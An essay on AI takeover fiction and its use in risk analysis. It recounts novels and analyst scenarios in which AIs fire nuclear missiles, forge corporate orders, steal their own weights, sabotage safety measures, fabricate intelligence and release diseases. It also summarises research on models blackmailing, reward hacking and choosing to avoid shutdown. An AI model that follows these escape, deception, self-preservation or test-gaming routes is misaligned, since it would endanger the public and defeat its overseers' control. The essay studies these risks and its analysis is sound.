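In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the American president gives a computer called Colossus irreversible control of the country's nuclear weapons because he believes an unemotional machine will be safer than people. Colossus soon detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and the two begin to exchange information. When their governments cut the link, each computer fires a missile at the other's country. The leaders restore the link, and the computers destroy the missiles in flight, but the explosions kill thousands of people.

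From then on, the two computers rule by threat. Scientists secretly try to disable the warheads during routine maintenance, but Colossus detects the sabotage, sets off a warhead and has a Soviet missile fired at Los Angeles.

This is Steckler's third route, in which people stand down because resistance is too dangerous. The computers need no robots or factories of their own because existing crews maintain the missiles. The plot also illustrates Ajeya Cotra's worry that AI systems defending rival countries might cooperate against both governments.

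Colossus and Guardian quickly develop scientific theories beyond human knowledge, so they are not good examples of weaker AI, but their threat hardly depends on this ability. A much less intelligent computer with the same weapons and a rule to fire when disconnected could also hold a country hostage. The president's decision to give up control permanently is the least believable step. The 2024 American and Chinese declaration on nuclear launches suggests that real leaders have little wish to do so.

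### Forged authority in *Avogadro Corp*

In *Avogadro Corp* (2011), by the software developer William Hertling, a large internet company has a program, ELOPe, that rewrites employees' emails to make them more persuasive. When the company threatens to cancel the project, its designer, David Ryan, gives the program a hidden directive to keep the project going. The team is delighted to receive extra servers and programmers, until it realises that the software is redirecting company funds and reassigning staff.

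ELOPe needs neither a body nor a bank account because companies give many of their orders by email, and a program that can alter messages can use the authority of whoever appears to have sent them. This is more plausible than a program that talks people into serving it, because an employee may approve a routine transfer without any persuasion. But a phone call to the supposed sender could expose ELOPe.

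In the novel, ELOPe soon begins to modify its own code and becomes sentient, according to the summary *Avogadro Corp. (2011)* (2024). The later plot therefore depends on a leap in ability that ELOPe did not need when it first manipulated the company.

On his blog, Hertling is more cautious than his novel about such leaps. He imagines an AI that runs on 10,000 computers and wants to test 1,000 improvements to itself. If each takes 10 hours of training and 2 hours of checks, and the AI tests them one at a time, a single round takes

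1,000 × 12 = 12,000 hours, or about 1.4 years.

AI companies now run many experiments at once, so this is a weak reason to expect slow progress today. But Hertling thinks AI could become dangerous without rapid self-improvement. If computing power doubled every 18 months, an AI that initially needed 10,000 computers would need about 100 after ten years and one after twenty, and copies could spread everywhere. He considers killer robots hardly worth discussing compared with more ordinary failures. For example, if automated transport stopped, people in cities with three days' supply of food would soon go hungry.

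### Management by headset in *Manna*

The takeover in Marshall Brain's *Manna* starts in a fast-food restaurant. Manna is a program that runs on a PC in the back room and uses data from the tills to predict when bins will fill up and toilets will need cleaning. It breaks every job into small steps and gives them to workers one at a time through headsets. A worker says "OK" after each step and hears the next one.

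Under Manna, the restaurant chain's performance nearly doubles. The chain dismisses more than 3,000 managers and assistant managers and saves about $250 million a year, so its competitors have to install similar software. Later versions can fire people and share their records with other employers' systems. If one system rejects a worker several times, that worker may never find another job. About half of American workers eventually take orders from Manna.

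Manna gains great power over people because it controls access to work and people need wages. It does this without violence, persuasion or any understanding of what it is doing. The story is also a useful correction to the idea that machines will take over manual jobs first, because the software replaces the managers and keeps the workers to observe and do physical work for it.

However, humans remain in control at the top. The chain's founder makes perhaps $20 million a year when the system arrives and $100 million later. He and other owners could presumably change or remove the software, at least at first, so *Manna* is mainly about employers dominating workers through a machine. The plot also depends on no union, court or government breaking up the shared blacklist, and on no employer offering better pay to attract good staff. The workers still have some leverage because the software cannot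 see or lift anything without them, though computers gain vision at the end of the second chapter.

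## What stories contribute to risk analysis and how they mislead

AI researchers write takeover stories too, partly to test their own arguments. An analyst writing an essay can say only that an AI "acquires resources," but a story's author has to decide whose money the AI takes and why nobody stops it, so readers can check whether that would work.

### Four takeover stories by analysts

*It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), a story by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, starts with an overnight experiment at a technology company. By luck, the experiment produces a program that understands it is an agent working for rewards. The program escapes through a flaw in a badly written website, exploits a bug to create cryptocurrency, and spends several hundred million dollars on computing power. It passes identity checks with stolen credentials and faked video calls.

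A very good programmer and fraudster could have done most of what the program has done up to this point. The plot needs superintelligence only later, when it takes over the internet and kills everyone with nanomachines.

The story is specific enough for readers to test parts of it. The program fills 50 terabytes and leaves the company in one night without triggering an alarm. The transfer would take 46 days at 100 megabits a second, but 11 hours at 10 gigabits a second. The escape therefore depends on a very fast connection that nobody is monitoring.

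Gwern also gives the program a reason to hurry. Only one copy has escaped, and it does not know whether anyone has noticed, so it acts at once even though hiding for years might be safer. Sotala's desperate AIs reason similarly. The lucky experiment is harder to accept. One reader asked why slightly less advanced models in the same world had not already taken over.

*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025) introduces superintelligence much earlier. Its AI, U3, is already superintelligent when it secretly gains control of its developer's computers. It sabotages safety measures, spreads to rival countries, uses fabricated intelligence to start a war between major powers, then releases engineered diseases. Hidden industrial bases and human collaborators allow it to outlast the remaining governments. The bases explain who would keep the machines running, which many takeover stories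 ignore. Fabricating intelligence might not require superintelligence, as the AI's invented report about a Chinese ship in 2026 suggests.

In *AI 2027*, the crucial betrayal comes just before superintelligence. Agent-4, a system that is better than people at AI research, has to design its successor and secretly makes it loyal to Agent-4. In one of the scenario's two endings, the successor becomes superintelligent, wins the government's trust and eventually takes over. In the other, the company discovers the problem and slows down.

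The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, includes a story about an AI called Sable. Sable steals its own weights, makes money, recruits people and releases a virus that causes cancer, mostly before it becomes superintelligent. The survivors turn to AI for treatments and to replace lost workers. In a review, Scott Alexander, who helped to write *AI 2027*, called the plot needlessly dramatic and objected that it relied on an invented technique to turn a fairly ordinary AI into a dangerous one overnight.

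All four plots include superintelligence at some stage, so none is a complete account of takeover by weaker AI. Most of the writers expect the human-level stage to be short. Superintelligence also makes plotting easier, because the AI can solve problems that the writer can't. *Daemon* and *Manna* are more informative about weaker systems because their writers could not rely on this.

### How *AI 2027* has fared

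*AI 2027* contains predictions with dates, which makes it unusually easy to check. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, published a similar scenario in 2021, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says a reader in 2025 could have mistaken the earlier scenario for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the previous four years.

In early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the new scenario's predictions for 2025. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, including unreliable personal assistants and increasingly independent coding agents, but results for the quantitative ones were more mixed.

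| Measure | *AI 2027* | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Date a leading company reached a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Some of the grades depend on what counts as the prediction. AI time horizons grew at 66 per cent of the pace shown in the curve that the group first published, but that graph contained an error. Compared with a typical curve from the group's actual model, the pace was 104 per cent. The forecasters also graded their own predictions, and a reader pointed out that they had never defined words such as "frequently".

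The scenario's prediction that AI would make software research 1.9 times faster by the end of 2026 has held up better. In November, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, although the two figures do not measure exactly the same thing.

A physicist who blogs as titotal found a deeper problem in 2025. In one version of the model behind the scenario, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, then even an infinite number of doublings takes only

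4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

The model would therefore predict unlimited time horizons within four years, however weak AI was at the start. People who read only the story would not have noticed this assumption.

The graded predictions are mainly about technology and business. They are good evidence that the forecasters understood the direction of AI progress, but weak evidence that an AI like Agent-4 would betray its developers.

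### Fictional evidence

In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky described a common mistake he called "generalization from fictional evidence", in which people discussing AI would bring up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* as if the films were records of real events. But screenwriters choose events that make a good film. For example, a war between people and machines has to be close enough to be exciting, so the machines in films usually have weaknesses that people can exploit.

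Even people who know a film is fiction can make this mistake. Someone who starts from *The Terminator* and corrects its less believable parts may still imagine robots and a war, and never consider a company that people depend on too much to shut down. Authors also remove evidence of failure, as Suarez did when he cut the Daemon's mistakes, so readers see mostly the successes.

### Why detail makes a story convincing

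Extra detail can make a story seem more likely while making it less probable. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy. In a 1983 paper, they described Linda, a bright and outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. They asked 142 students which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second option was the choice of 85 per cent, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. For any two events A and B,

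P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A).

Professional forecasters made the same mistake. At a conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group to estimate the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 per cent in the first group and 0.47 per cent in the second. The invasion gave people a reason for the break in relations, which made the break easier to imagine.

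Takeover stories work in a similar way. In Clymer's story, the war explains why governments are too weak to respond to the diseases, and the hidden bases explain how U3 survives the collapse. Each explanation makes the plot more convincing, but every event he adds makes the exact sequence less likely. This does not make takeover by other routes less likely.

People can also underestimate possibilities that nobody has described to them. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed this in 1978 with lists of reasons why a car might not start. When they left out major causes, such as ignition faults, people, including experienced mechanics, raised their estimates for "all other problems" far too little. Several very different scenarios can therefore improve an estimate by reminding analysts of routes to takeover they had missed, while one gripping scenario may only make them overrate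 the route it describes.

The wording of a question also affects how often people make this error. In a problem about heart attacks, Tversky and Kahneman reduced the error rate from 65 to 25 per cent by asking for numbers of people out of 100 instead of percentages. A reader of *AI 2027* could similarly imagine 100 possible futures and estimate how many include any AI takeover, and then how many of those follow the scenario's plot.

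### Films and public opinion

Researchers have found connections between fiction and public views of AI, but have had difficulty showing which causes which. For *Scary Robots* (2019), Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal surveyed people in the United Kingdom and found that a quarter thought AI meant robots. They also presented eight common ideas about AI's future, four hopeful and four fearful, and only two aroused more excitement than concern. The survey did not measure how far films or novels had shaped these feelings.

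Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter looked for a more direct link in a 2018 study of American attitudes to "killer robots". People who had watched more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons. The films may have influenced them, but people who already distrusted such weapons may also have chosen to watch more of them.

The opposite mistake is to reject a risk because it resembles a film. Steckler fears that security officials will make this mistake. Screenwriters would probably have invented murderous computers whether or not real ones would be dangerous, so the resemblance is hardly evidence either way.

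Real events can also be less believable than fiction. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, remarked that the attack on Hugging Face would have seemed too contrived as a story. Novelists have to avoid coincidences and corporate carelessness that readers would find implausible, so they may leave out the confusion that occurs in real accidents.

### *WarGames* and Reagan's directive

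In the film *WarGames* (1983), a teenager dials into a military computer and starts what he thinks is a game. The computer nearly launches real nuclear missiles because it cannot tell the game from a war. President Ronald Reagan watched the film that June and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like it could happen. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory* (2016), Vessey told him a week later that the problem was much worse than he thought. In September 1984, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on the security of government computers and communications.

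This was a good use of fiction, because Reagan took a question from the film and got the answer from people who could investigate it. The film also drew on earlier research, since its writers had consulted Willis Ware, a RAND computer scientist who had warned in 1967 about the dangers of networked computers. But the popular film got a president's attention, which Ware's warning had failed to do.

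The government's response concerned ordinary break-ins and spying rather than a computer that mistakes a game for a war. The directive was also controversial because it gave the National Security Agency a role in protecting civilian computers. Congress restricted that role in 1987.

### Whether stories could teach AI to misbehave

Stories might also affect the risk directly by influencing the AI systems that learn from them. In Gwern's story, the escaped program has read a web page about an evil AI named Clippy and noticed that its own situation is similar. It begins to consider what Clippy would do, and whenever it acts like Clippy, it becomes more confident that it is Clippy.

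Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, described a real version of this danger in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (2025). A language model first learns to predict enormous amounts of text, during pretraining, and its developer then teaches it to behave as a helpful assistant, during post-training. If much of the pretraining text about powerful AI describes it as hostile, the model may learn to expect hostility from an AI and become hostile itself.

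Models are trained on a great deal of fiction. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) cites a finding by the journalist Alex Reisner that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA model were fiction. Turner's concern also covers research papers and news reports.

During training, Claude 4 sometimes behaved like the deceptive AI in an earlier Anthropic experiment, probably because its training data included transcripts the researchers had published. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* reports this case and Turner's observation that real misbehaviour closely resembles what people had predicted online. Turner offers three explanations: the predictions were right, researchers find only what they look for, or the predictions influenced the models. He calls the last "pretty hypothetical".

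### Experiments with documents about bad behaviour

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, January 2025) tested whether training a model on documents about reward hacking could make it reward hack, meaning get a high score by violating the intention of a task. One set of invented documents described Claude as prone to reward hacking, and another said it never did this. Neither set contained examples of a model reward hacking.

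In the largest model, the first set increased reward hacking from 4.7 to 9.1 per cent, and the second reduced it to 3.5 per cent. One of the other models did not get worse after training on the first set. Realistic post-training removed nearly all of the increase in the most serious behaviour, such as deception and tampering with tests, though some milder effects remained. The researchers also used up to 150 million tokens of text about one subject, far more than a model would ordinarily be trained on.

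AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* cites post-training as a reason not to worry that scenarios such as *AI 2027* will cause misalignment. It argues that Claude does not behave like the Terminator, and that one more story is "a drop in the ocean". The group has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the experiment supports it. A reader objected that, in situations too different from their post-training, models might revert to characters from their pretraining data.

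Kutasov and colleagues later gave this explanation for Claude's blackmail in Anthropic's tests, and they think Claude most likely learned the role from science fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that the effect of its safety training depended partly on that name.

They then trained a model on documents about Claude's principles and on stories about admirable AI. Its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In further experiments, the benefits of this kind of training lasted through later training.

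This is good evidence that stories can improve behaviour, but not that science fiction caused the original problem. To test that, Anthropic would have had to remove the science fiction from the training data and train the model again. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes the company as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil", which could also include essays, research and news.

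### Changing what a model reads from the start

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, came closer to a direct test. They trained four versions of a small model from scratch, changing only the text about AI. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed, including mentions of fictional villains such as HAL 9000. For the other two, they added invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one version and well for the other.

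Each model then answered thousands of questions that offered an AI assistant a choice between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown. The added documents described situations similar to those in one set of questions but not in the other. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

| Training text | Situations covered by the added documents | Other situations |
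|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding bad examples therefore had only a small effect on the first set of questions and none on the second. Good examples had a much larger effect, which extended to new situations. They worked better than removing discussion of AI, perhaps because a model trained on almost no text about difficult choices has no good example to follow.

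After post-training, though, the model with added text about misaligned AI made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. But when they added such text only late in pretraining, some of the harm persisted.

The experiment used models with 6.9 billion weights, far fewer than leading systems have, and trained each version only once. It measured which action a model chose when answering questions, not what the model would do as an agent. The documents included research papers and news articles as well as fiction, so the results do not show how much of the effect came from stories.

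### Stories about people

Removing every fictional robot from the training data might not stop models from learning harmful behavior from stories, because they also learn from human characters. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person advises another. In 100 of the stories, the person asking for help becomes rude and the adviser starts giving subtly harmful advice, while the rest contain no sabotage.

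After this training, the model gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations with rude users and in none with polite users. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice to rude users in 0.9 per cent of conversations. In related experiments, models copied helpful characters more readily than dismissive ones. A likeable character who occasionally betrays someone might therefore influence an AI assistant more than an obvious villain would.

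However, the stories were very short and repeated the same pattern, and the researchers trained the model on them after its ordinary training. A novel among millions of other training documents would probably have a much weaker effect. *The Storyteller in the Model* (2026) adds that developers repeatedly retrain models on human judgements, which makes the influence of stories hard to isolate.

### What writers and developers could do

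Rather than asking people to stop writing about dangerous AI, Turner recommends changing the training, for example by removing some texts or labelling them so that the model treats them differently. Public discussion helps people notice the danger. Developers can also add stories about trustworthy AI with little loss of ability. In the experiments by Tice and colleagues, adding such stories lowered average scores on ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

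Removing some material from training data may also help people catch a model that tries to evade security measures. Alek Westover of Redwood Research argues that a model that has never read about such measures would have to work out how to evade them, and would be more likely to make a noticeable mistake. This applies more to technical papers on monitoring than to novels, since few novels describe a real company's defences.

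Training AI systems on better stories would not remove every cause of misalignment. A science fiction writer commenting on Transformer's article argued that seeking power is as reasonable for a real AI as for a fictional one. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were trying to pass their tests, a goal that did not depend on imitating a fictional villain.
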